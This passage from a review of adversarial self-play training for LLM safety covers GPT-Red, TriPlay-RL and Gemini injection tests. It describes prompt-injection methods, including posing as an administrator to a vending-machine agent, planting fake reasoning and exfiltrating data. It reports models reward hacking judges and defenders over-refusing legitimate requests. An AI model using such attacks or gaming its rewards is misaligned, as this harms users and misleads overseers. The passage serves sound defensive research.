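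Another version kept the separate models and the new rewards, but used scores and a training algorithm closer to the one Liu and colleagues used. Its attack success rates were 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7%. This suggests that separating the models and changing the rewards explain only part of the advantage over the earlier method, though Paulus and colleagues caution that better tuning might improve this version. Their runs also used up to 768 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 8 to 16 for a typical run by Liu and colleagues.

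Against adaptive attacks, the full method reduced PAIR's success rate on Qwen from 45% to 7%, compared with 37% for Liu and colleagues' model. The gradient search GCG succeeded 25% of the time against the full method and 23% against Liu and colleagues' model. Paulus and colleagues focused mainly on readable attacks, and their method's advantage is largely limited to those.

On Llama 3.1 8B, some of the extra safety came from over-refusal. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 99% to 70%. A Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained with the earlier method answered 73%, but Liu and colleagues measured 94% for their own model, so this comparison may understate how well the earlier method performs.

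The attacker is useful on its own. Paulus and colleagues sampled ten attacks per goal from it, with no further search, and achieved 56% of the goals against the original Qwen model, compared with 45% for PAIR and 62% for GCG.

### Training the judge as well

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. All three started as copies of the same Qwen3 model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The defender received −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe reply that offered useful guidance. The judge learned to sort replies into these three classes from labels chosen by a majority vote of several other models. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, by contrast, refusing a harmful request earns a higher reward than giving safe guidance.

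The 14B attacker's success rate against Qwen3 8B rose from 22% to 68% over 16 rounds. The 14B defender's failure rate on JailbreakBench fell from 31.5% to 4.6% over ten rounds, and its scores on reasoning tests barely changed. The judge's accuracy rose from 97% to 98% in the 14B version, but only from 55% to 64% in the 8B version. The judge's verdicts set both players' rewards, and even after training the 8B judge was wrong about more than a third of the test replies. Tan and colleagues didn't test training the attacker and defender with a fixed judge, so the benefit of training the judge is unknown.

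They tested what kept the attacks varied. They trained some attackers without updating the defender or the judge, and trained others without a penalty for repeating earlier attacks. In the table, a higher variety score means the attacks are less alike. Nemotron 8B is an easy target and Llama 3.1 8B is a hard one.

| Attacker's training | Variety | Success on Nemotron 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
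|---|---|---|---|
| All three models learn, with penalty | 0.588 | 85% | 6.6% |
| All three models learn, no penalty | 0.514 | 91% | 6.0% |
| Attacker alone, with penalty | 0.156 | 95% | 2.8% |
| Attacker alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98% | 0.2% |

Training against a changing defender kept the attacks far more varied than the penalty did. The attacker trained alone without a penalty did best on the easy target, where one trick was enough, but almost never succeeded on the hard one. A 6.6% success rate is low, though, so variety alone didn't produce a strong attacker.

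Tan and colleagues don't analyse whether their game has an equilibrium. They warn that one of the three models may improve too fast for the others and destabilise training, and that repeated rounds may amplify the judge's mistakes.

### GPT-Red's threat model and tools

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, the attacker it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red mainly targets agents that read email, browse the web or write code, and its main attacks are prompt injections.

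GPT-Red can change one tool response, or a few unprivileged files, in the defender's task, such as a search result or a market report that the defender has downloaded. It can't change privileged files, such as one containing a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. OpenAI usually shows GPT-Red the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go. GPT-Red can also query the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and it often sees the probabilities that the defender assigned to its output. A real attacker would usually know less. Someone who plants text on a web page, for instance, can't normally read the request that will bring an agent there.

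To try an attack, GPT-Red saves it in a file and passes the file to a tool. The tool inserts the attack into the task, runs the defender, and returns what the defender did along with feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It also has a terminal, so it can write programs that test many versions at once.

In one exercise, the defender had to report the first European car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it report a different brand. GPT-Red wrote a script that ran five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the four reliable versions.

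### A round of training

Each round of the game has seven steps:

1. The training system selects a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. It gives the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The drafts don't count towards the result.
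4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which earn a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Graders check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards are usually not zero-sum. A defender can ignore an injection and still fail to do what the user asked, in which case neither side fully succeeds. Requiring the defender to finish the task also prevents it from doing well by refusing to read email or open web pages.

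Such a game needs many realistic tasks, which OpenAI gets by converting the tasks it already uses to train ordinary abilities. In one example, a user asks for a PDF agenda for a children's sports camp, and the defender searches the web for drills. The attacker can alter a search result to try to get the defender to add a line telling parents to wire their fees to the attacker's account. OpenAI reuses the original task and its tools, and adds only a place for the attack, a goal for the attacker and a check for success. It can convert new kinds of training tasks in the same way.

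The converted tasks cover web browsing, email and calendars, calls to other software, and coding. Some require the attacker to hide its instructions in an image while preserving the facts that the user's task depends on. OpenAI also included jailbreaks, both in single messages and in longer conversations. Jailbreaks are scored with a rubric that measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so the attacker can earn partial credit.

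GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against a range of OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI gives no absolute figure for the compute used, but says the run took about as much as the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models, and that this makes it the largest documented safety training run.

### What the smaller experiments isolate

Before the full run, OpenAI tested parts of the design separately, mostly on instruction-conflict tasks from IH-Challenge. These experiments are its best evidence about self-play itself, because the researchers could change one element and keep the rest the same. OpenAI reports the results mainly as curves.

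One experiment tested whether an attacker benefits from seeing the defender's replies. The attacker, whose weights stayed fixed, was a model without the usual training to refuse. With the same number of queries to the defender, it succeeded on more tasks by repeatedly revising one attack than by making independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries. Bayoumi and colleagues had found no significant benefit from feedback, but their attacker was a much smaller model with only ten attempts per goal. Feedback may help only attackers capable enough to use it.

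OpenAI then trained a smaller GPT-5 model against each of three attackers. The first was a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, the second was a fixed model that could test drafts on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is the most direct evidence that training the attacker produces a better defender, and it agrees with the smaller gain that Paulus and colleagues measured. However, OpenAI drew most of its tests for this kind of attack from its own trained attackers, which may favour a defender trained against a similar attacker.

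During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. That pattern alone could mean that the two were cycling through the same strategies. To check, OpenAI tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker was not just forgetting old methods as it learned new ones. This test did not establish whether the defender also retained what it had learned, but its robustness to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily.

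In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each successful attack against the other eight. Many didn't work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. Since the defenders were frozen, this variety came from the differences between them and not from their learning. A developer with several existing models could get some of the same benefit without training any defenders. Tan and colleagues likewise found that an attacker trained against several models did better on all three of their test models than one trained against a single defender.

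### How well the finished attacker performs

The production run combined a stronger starting model, more tasks, more defenders and far more compute. OpenAI didn't repeat the run with any one of these removed, so GPT-Red's results show what the combination can do but not how much self-play contributed.

Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, comparing the two at least shows the effect of the training as a whole. OpenAI gave both models ten unfamiliar tasks that required making a coding agent leak data, and ran each three times. The two models did about equally well on the easy tasks. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

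GPT-Red beat human red-teamers by 84% to 13% on indirect-injection scenarios from a public 2025 contest, in which OpenAI used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people probably comes from being able to test drafts rather than from its training. But GPT-Red still outperformed GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of test queries.

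Human testers are still needed despite this result. The contest fixed the scenarios in advance, so the comparison measures skill at attacking a known weak point, not at noticing one that nobody has considered. OpenAI warns that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. It also gave GPT-Red less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. The Next Web's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) reports that the attacker is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers still find things it misses.

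GPT-Red can find attacks its developers didn't expect. An early version found an attack that plants text resembling the defender's private reasoning, which the defender then treated as its own earlier conclusions. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, compared this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it. The attack was new to OpenAI, but another research group discovered it independently at about the same time.

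GPT-Red also succeeded against an agent running a real vending machine. Andon Labs, a company that builds AI agents, had installed the machine in OpenAI's office and put the agent in charge of its prices and stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation. It then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Its attacks can therefore carry over from a simulation to a live system, though this is a single case.

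OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal so that outsiders can't use it to attack other agents. This also makes it hard for them to check how much of its success depends on OpenAI's own models and tools.

### Whether each side will keep improving the other

OpenAI hopes to create what it calls a flywheel, in which training against GPT-Red makes the next model more robust, training against that model produces a better attacker, and that attacker is used to train a still more robust model. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, according to its paper, or GPT-5.3, according to its announcement. It reports that each new model has been more robust than the last.

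That record is consistent with attacker and defender making each other better, but doesn't establish that they did. OpenAI's models also became more capable over the same period, and the company changed other parts of their training. Either could have improved robustness without a better attacker. The small experiments do show attacker and defender improving together, but only within one training run on a limited set of tasks.

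GPT-5.6 also didn't take part in the self-play. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. This is closer to training on a stored collection of attacks, though GPT-Red is a much better source for them. The controlled experiment suggests that an attacker that keeps learning would have helped more, but OpenAI hasn't shown this for a production model.

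The loop could stall if the defender becomes too good. GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the new model, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Suppose that an attacker with this success rate trains in groups of 16 independent attempts, as Tava's did, and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The chance that a group contains any success at all is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{16}\approx 0.8\%.$$

In more than 99% of groups, every attempt would earn the same reward, so the attacker would learn nothing from them. *MART* ran short of useful attacks much earlier, when one in ten still worked. OpenAI's attacker is partly protected from this because it can revise drafts before submitting them and learn from partial signals such as the defender's word probabilities. Including weaker defenders in training also lets more of its attacks succeed, though the skills it learns against them may not work on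 the strongest defender.

An attacker can also stop succeeding because the game is too narrow. If the rules let it edit only one tool response, the defender may become nearly unbeatable under those rules but remain vulnerable to an attack spread over several documents. People remain part of the process partly because someone has to notice such gaps and add new kinds of tasks.

Cost is another constraint, because if each stronger attacker requires a training run as large as a production model's, only a few companies can keep training attacker and defender against each other. Choquette-Choo told reporters that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". The expense makes it harder for criminals to copy GPT-Red, but also for smaller developers to defend their models in the same way.

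OpenAI has continued to use the method. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which reached ChatGPT users in October 2026. In tests using the GPT-Red method, the models resisted 99.99% and 99.79% of direct injections, respectively, and scored 97.13% and 95.80% on indirect ones. These figures cover only the defender's half of the flywheel. The other half would require training a new attacker against models this robust and having it find weaknesses that GPT-Red could not.

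## How attack-based rewards can mislead training

Training an attacker and a defender against each other works only as well as the rule that decides who won. That rule is a rough substitute for what the developer wants, and training tends to reinforce behavior that exploits its mistakes, because a reward earned through a mistake counts as much as any other. Researchers call this reward hacking. Both sides can do it, and when one side exploits a mistake, the other can learn the wrong behavior in response.

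### Attacks that fool the judge

Suppose a model judges whether the publisher's chatbot has revealed a murderer. The attacker's genuine attacks succeed 2% of the time. The attacker also sometimes asks the chatbot for a monologue in the voice of a nervous suspect. These monologues reveal nothing, but the judge mistakes 10% of them for confessions. In 500 attempts of each kind, the attacker earns 10 rewards for genuine attacks and 50 for monologues. Training therefore shifts it towards monologues until it rarely tries anything else.

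The chatbot loses a point for every monologue the judge wrongly flags, so it learns to stop writing them, and readers lose a harmless feature. The measured attack success rate then falls from 10% to almost nothing, but genuine attacks would still succeed 2% of the time because the chatbot has hardly trained on any.

If the judge detects every genuine success, the attacker earns more reward by fooling it whenever its false positive rate on some style of reply, such as monologues, is higher than the success rate of genuine attacks. A judge can therefore be good enough early in training and inadequate later. While genuine attacks work 30% of the time, the attacker earns less by eliciting monologues. Once the defender has cut that rate to 2%, monologues earn the most reward, even though the judge hasn't changed.

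*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the term explicit judge hacking when a search guided by the judge's score finds an attack that the judge wrongly counts as successful, and implicit judge hacking when repeated attempts alone produce one. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to both because it samples many attacks and then reinforces the ones that scored well.

Guo and colleagues give two examples of judges that wrongly credited the attacker. In one, the system message told the defender to label a text "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and the attacker, writing as the developer, asked for a capitalized label. The defender correctly answered in lower case, but the judge named the attacker the winner. In the other, the judge did the same after the attacker tried to talk the defender out of replying in JSON and the defender replied in JSON anyway. Training on such verdicts would penalize a defender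 for following the right instruction.

A common check is to score the finished models with a judge that was not used in training. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains an attacker to hold longer conversations, calls reward hacking a fundamental challenge for this kind of red-teaming. It used a separate judge for the final test and found that human ratings largely agreed with the automated scores. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with a judge from a different model family, and their usual judge still rated it safer than the original model. These checks can detect errors peculiar to the training judge but are less useful against errors that judges share.

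### Attacks that break the rules

An attacker can also succeed by changing something that no real adversary controls, such as the format of a search tool's results. OpenAI uses programs and language models to filter out such attacks when it trains GPT-Red. Some filters require the attack to match the expected format of a tool's response, and others limit its length. OpenAI reviewed the filters qualitatively and judged them highly effective, but it gives no error rates.

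Giving rejected attacks a reward of 0 deters rule-breaking only if a valid attempt has a higher expected reward. Suppose a successful attack earns 1 and a failed one −1. An attacker that succeeds 2% of the time can expect $0.02-0.98=-0.96$ per valid attempt, so it would do better to break the rules every time and collect 0. If a failed attack also earns 0, an invalid attack earns the same as a failed one. Padmakumar and colleagues gave output with no usable attack a reward of −0.2, which was lower than the reward for a valid attack that failed.

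In jailbreaks, an attacker could cheat in a different way, by pasting in dangerous instructions and asking for a translation. The reply would score highly on OpenAI's harm rubric, even though the user would have learned nothing new. OpenAI therefore rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation, which may exclude some strange messages that a real attacker could send.

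Ambiguous rules are harder to filter because the attack itself can be valid. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted Chinese characters as a violation. Most people would call that reply sensible, but a defender trained on this verdict would learn to avoid Chinese. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such edge cases.

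The attacker can also make a task so hard that the defender fails for reasons unrelated to security. In another of OpenAI's examples, the defender had to reply in valid JSON, and the attacker asked for a structure at least 50 levels deep. Language models easily lose count of the brackets, which makes the JSON invalid. Training on this failure mostly teaches the defender to count brackets.

### Goals that a program can check

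Guo and colleagues chose the tasks in IH-Challenge, a training set they released in March 2026, to avoid these problems. Each task has an instruction from a trusted party, a blank space for the attacker's message, and a short program that checks the reply. The instruction might be to keep a PIN secret, avoid certain words, or extract a city's name from a message in a strict format. Some tasks combine up to six such rules.

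The attacker controls only the less trusted message, and the program checks only whether the reply obeys the trusted instruction, so the attacker can't change the criterion. A language model drafted the tasks, the programs, and sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers kept a task only if its program sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed the remaining tasks by hand. They also chose instructions that are easy to follow, so that a failure would usually mean the defender had obeyed the wrong party.

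They used the tasks to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against an attacker that revised its messages using the defender's results. The model's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84% to 94%. In a separate exercise, 127 human red-teamers who could refine their attacks as they went succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model and 12% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained one (an average of 52, compared with 33).

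The gains extended to tasks that no simple program can grade. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour on difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. However, the trained model's replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71% before. An attacker then trained against the finished model also got steadily better at breaking it.

Using a program to check results removes the judge's inconsistency but not every mistake, as the Chinese reply shows. Guo and colleagues suggest that program-checked rewards may be necessary for training attacker and defender together on a large scale, because training could otherwise drift away from real robustness. Four months later, however, OpenAI's large-scale training of GPT-Red used both program-checked tasks and tasks graded by rubrics.

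*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) relies on programs even more heavily. Each task contains two conflicting instructions for processing a text. A program carries out each instruction to produce the reply the model should prefer and the one it should reject, so neither reply depends on a judge's opinion.

### Why refusing everything can be the best strategy

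A defender can also exploit its reward. For example, the recruiter's software agent has to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The table compares a reward for avoiding a violation with one that also requires the agent to finish the recruiter's task.

| What the agent does | Reward for no violation | Reward for no violation and a finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to open the CV | 1 | 0 |
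| Scores the CV and ignores the hidden instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys the hidden instruction | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent resists the hidden instruction 95% of the time when it attempts the task. Under the first reward, attempting the task earns 0.95 on average and refusing earns 1, so training favours refusal. Inventing a score without reading the CV would also earn 1. Under the second reward, attempting the task still earns 0.95 on average, but refusing earns 0.

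A small bonus for finishing the task may not be enough. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent resists when it attempts the task, and let $c$ be a bonus, added to the 1 for avoiding a violation, when it also finishes. Attempting the task then earns $p(1+c)$ on average and refusing earns 1, so attempting is better only if

$$c > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A bonus of about 0.05 is enough to make attempting the task more rewarding than refusing for an agent that resists attacks 95% of the time, but an agent that resists half the time needs a bonus above 1. A bonus that suits a robust model could therefore teach a weak one to refuse, and an agent that always refuses stops producing attempts it could learn from. Rewarding the agent only when it both resists the attack and finishes the task avoids this problem.

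When the agent is rewarded for completing the user's task, the attack must also leave that task possible. If the attacker deleted the candidate's work history, the agent would lose its reward even if it ignored the hidden instruction. GPT-Red must therefore preserve the facts and figures needed for the user's task when it replaces an image in a document.

Jailbreaks need a different remedy, because a defender shouldn't complete a harmful request. In the game that Liu and colleagues designed, the remedy is to include harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. Refusing a harmless message gives the defender $2r$ less reward than helping, where $r$ is the reward for choosing correctly. If a share $q$ of the messages is harmless, refusing everything lowers the average reward per message by $2qr$ compared with refusing only the harmful ones. That reduction is $r$ when half the messages are harmless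 but only $0.2r$ when a tenth are.

The attacker can weaken this penalty by rewriting harmless requests into harmful ones. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the intent of the original request.

Guo and colleagues compare the defender with a model that does whatever it is told. In one task, both models must keep a PIN secret, and the harmless request is for a made-up PIN to use in testing. The attacker tries to rewrite this request so that it sounds forbidden and the defender refuses, while the obedient model still answers correctly. If the rewrite asked for the real PIN, the obedient model would reveal it, showing that the rewrite had changed the meaning of the request.

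### Measured over-refusal after adversarial training

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They gave two small Llama models 5,000 jailbreaks, sampled 64 replies to each, and kept the jailbreaks that worked sometimes but not always. They then trained each model on the half that had worked most often, paired with that model's own safe replies. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The look-alikes are harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

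| Training | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless requests only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The model trained only on jailbreaks mostly learned to refuse anything written like a jailbreak, which made it look the most robust. The share of jailbreak look-alikes it answered fell from 78% to 16%, and attack success likewise fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Refusing four-fifths of all jailbreak-like messages at random would have produced nearly the same figures. Training on ordinary requests alone raised refusals much less, so the attacks were the main cause of the increase.

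Adding look-alikes to the training data made the model better at telling them from jailbreaks. After training on the hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes, it answered about two-thirds as many look-alikes as the original model and complied with fewer than half as many attacks. It still refused 49% of look-alikes. Using random jailbreaks instead reduced these refusals further but let more attacks through.

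A second test of jailbreaks suggests that some of the original gain depended on over-refusal. On that test, training on jailbreaks alone cut the attack success rate from 3.2% to 0.3%, but adding look-alikes raised it back to 2.9%. The 3-billion-parameter model kept more of its gain. Its rate fell from 6.5% to 0% with jailbreaks alone and rose to only 1.8% when look-alikes were added.

Other methods have produced even more refusals. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, which trains a model to stay safe while an attacker disturbs its internal activity. It made Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly resistant to harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests the model answered in XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound unsafe, fell from 92% to 0.4%. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 95% to 55% with the same training. Liu and colleagues' own method left both models answering about as many of these requests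 as before.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) presents a method that trains a model to draft an answer and then check it for safety. The paper reports that this model answered 96% of the harmless XSTest requests, while a model trained with STAIR-DPO, another strong jailbreak defence, answered 64%. The paper's model was also more robust overall, although STAIR-DPO did slightly better against a few attacks.

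Guo and colleagues measured what happened when they removed the harmless look-alikes from IH-Challenge. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

A developer who looked only at robustness and safety would choose the second model, which is much less useful. Training on the full set raised GPT-5-Mini's score on the set's own over-refusal tasks from 79% to 100%, but its score on a separate over-refusal test barely changed (91% before and 90% after). The training therefore prevented new over-refusal on that test without reducing existing over-refusal.

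General tests of ability can miss all of this. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it word by word. With two defences that add text to the prompt, Self-Reminder and RPO, the models refused fewer than 1% of questions about science, maths and programming, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points. Nothing in the science and maths questions sounded dangerous, so the models had little reason to refuse them.

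### Learning the attacker's habits

A defender may also learn to recognise superficial features of the attacks it trained on. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to resist prompt injections. In the training data, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and checked whether the model answered both.

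| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The defended models had learned to disregard whatever came second rather than to refuse all exam questions, since they usually answered the first one. An agent with this tendency could ignore legitimate material near the end of a long document, and a test that counted only successful injections would record this as robustness.

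Li and colleagues also found that words common in attacks, such as "override", can trigger refusals of harmless text. LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, flagged 9% of ordinary harmless prompts and 59% of harmless prompts containing such words. The words explain only a small part of this gap, because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. LakeraGuard still flagged 48% of the second set after the researchers removed the words. For another detector, ProtectAI, removing them cut the rate from 54% to 24%.

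They argue that defended models also do worse on unfamiliar subjects. Most of their figures for this match the averages from the two-question test, so these figures can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar subject from that of position. The evidence for the position habit is much stronger. Li and colleagues suggest breaking such habits by adding harmless examples that share the attacks' surface features.

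### Scoring the request and the reply separately

A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" does not show why a defender succeeded or failed. Liu and colleagues label the request and the reply separately, which distinguishes a sensible refusal from a needless one.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a similar division at Scale AI. Graders first rate the request without seeing the reply, because a harmless reply can make the request look innocent and a dangerous reply can make it look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brings the user to causing harm. For example, providing a working security scanner is a medium-severity failure if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical failure if the user named a target.

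The graders also write four versions of the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses a legitimate version fails the test. This matters especially in cybersecurity, where most people who ask for help are developers, students and defenders. Oathout and colleagues describe a way of testing models but offer no evidence that using their scores as a training reward would produce a better safeguard.

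OpenAI has trained models with a reward based on the content of the reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a penalty that grows with the severity of the harm and a reward for helping, either directly or by pointing the user to something safe. A model asked a borderline chemistry question can then get a higher reward for explaining the general principle than for refusing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer on such questions and more helpful than the earlier model o3, and that GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, but OpenAI also saw gains in controlled experiments.

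### How each failure appears in the data

Mistakes that favour the attacker make a safeguard look weaker than it is, while those that favour the defender make it look stronger. The two kinds of mistake should have different observable effects.

| Failure | Safeguard looks | What the developer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker fools the judge | Weaker | People or a second judge reject many of the recorded successes |
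| The attacker changes something it couldn't control | Weaker | The attack fails when someone delivers it through a real web page or email |
| The attacker supplies the harmful text | Weaker | The harmful content in the reply is already in the prompt |
| The attacker exploits an ambiguous rule | Weaker | Many different models fail the same task, and people disagree with the verdict |
| The defender refuses too much | Stronger | Refusals of look-alikes rise and agents finish fewer tasks |
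| The defender learns the attacker's habits | Stronger | Reworded attacks work much better, and harmless text with the same features triggers refusals |
| The defender's harmful replies escape the judge | Stronger | People find harmful replies among those the judge passed |

Training can turn an overestimate of vulnerability into an underestimate. Before training, the suspect monologues made the publisher's chatbot look five times as vulnerable as it was to genuine attacks. Afterwards, the chatbot no longer produced the monologues but the attacker kept asking for them, so the chatbot looked almost invulnerable. The success rate alone would suggest excellent progress, but reading the successes recorded before training would have shown that most of them revealed nothing.

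## When a developer's own tests measure robustness

A developer who trains a model on attacks and then tests it with similar ones will almost always find that fewer attacks succeed. This drop is evidence of robustness only if a model that had merely learned to resist the training attacks would have done badly on the test.

### What a measurement needs

Before testing, a developer should be able to state the claim that a good result would support. The publisher might claim that a reader who knows the chatbot's instructions and can send 50 messages will get the murderer's name for at most 5% of its novels. This claim includes a threat model and a budget. To support the "at most", the publisher needs an attacker that developed its messages against the finished chatbot with every classifier switched on, because real readers will face that version. It also needs a judge with a known error rate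 to decide whether the attacker got the name. The test must use novels and messages that the chatbot never trained on, or the publisher won't learn much about how the chatbot will handle future readers. The publisher also has to report how well the chatbot still serves honest readers.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind wrote such a specification for its Gemini models. The attacker sends the user an email or shares a calendar event, and the user asks Gemini to summarise it. The attack succeeds only if Gemini then makes a valid function call that passes on private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same text has to work in many conversations. The researchers developed each attack on one set of invented conversations,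 tested it on 500 others, and recorded how many queries it took to find. In every set-up, at least one of their three search methods found an attack that succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations. Finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

They also tried eight added defences, first with attacks developed on the undefended model and then with adaptive attacks, developed against each defence. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. In the other eight, the non-adaptive attacks did better, possibly because the defence made the search's feedback noisy without removing the weakness. A developer should therefore run both kinds and report whichever result is worse for the defence.

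Checking the judge can change a result too. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on requests for disallowed content, it found that a low score for hateful content came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Training against that score would have taught the model to refuse legitimate translations.

### How far the test is from the training

Held-out tests differ in how far they are from the training data. The table runs from the nearest to the farthest.

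| What is new in the test | What the test can expose |
|---|---|
| The attacks, but not the attacker or the tasks | The model memorised particular texts |
| The tasks | The model resists attacks only in familiar situations |
| The domain, such as coding after training on email | The model's resistance is limited to one kind of work |
| The attacker | The model learned one program's habits |
| People as attackers | The model resists only what programs come up with |

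Even the test closest to the training data needs care, because automated attackers generate many near-copies of the same attack. If a developer randomly splits 10,000 such attacks into training and test halves, most of the test attacks will have a near-copy in the training half, and a model that memorised the training half will pass.

Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that exploited several tools, including email, and held out the calendar tasks for testing. The table gives the success rates of attacks newly developed against each model.

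| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, a tree search over readable text | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, in which one model writes and another suggests changes | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

One familiar task and one unfamiliar task aren't enough to settle how well Gemini's resistance carries over to new tasks. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on the familiar email task and only 5 on the unfamiliar calendar task, which might suggest that Gemini had learned to resist attacks in emails in particular, but the other two methods' success rates fell more on the calendar task. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, which may also have affected the results. All three methods had helped to generate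 the training attacks, so none of these results involves a new attack method.

A test on unfamiliar tasks can still be too easy if the attacks are old. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were absent from training. The attacks' success rate dropped from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without adaptive attacks, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

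Gemini 2.5's developers checked its usefulness with a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' replies, and it matched other top models. That makes a broad loss of quality unlikely. But the leaderboard is a poor check for over-refusal in agents, because few people there ask for help with emails that look like attacks.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

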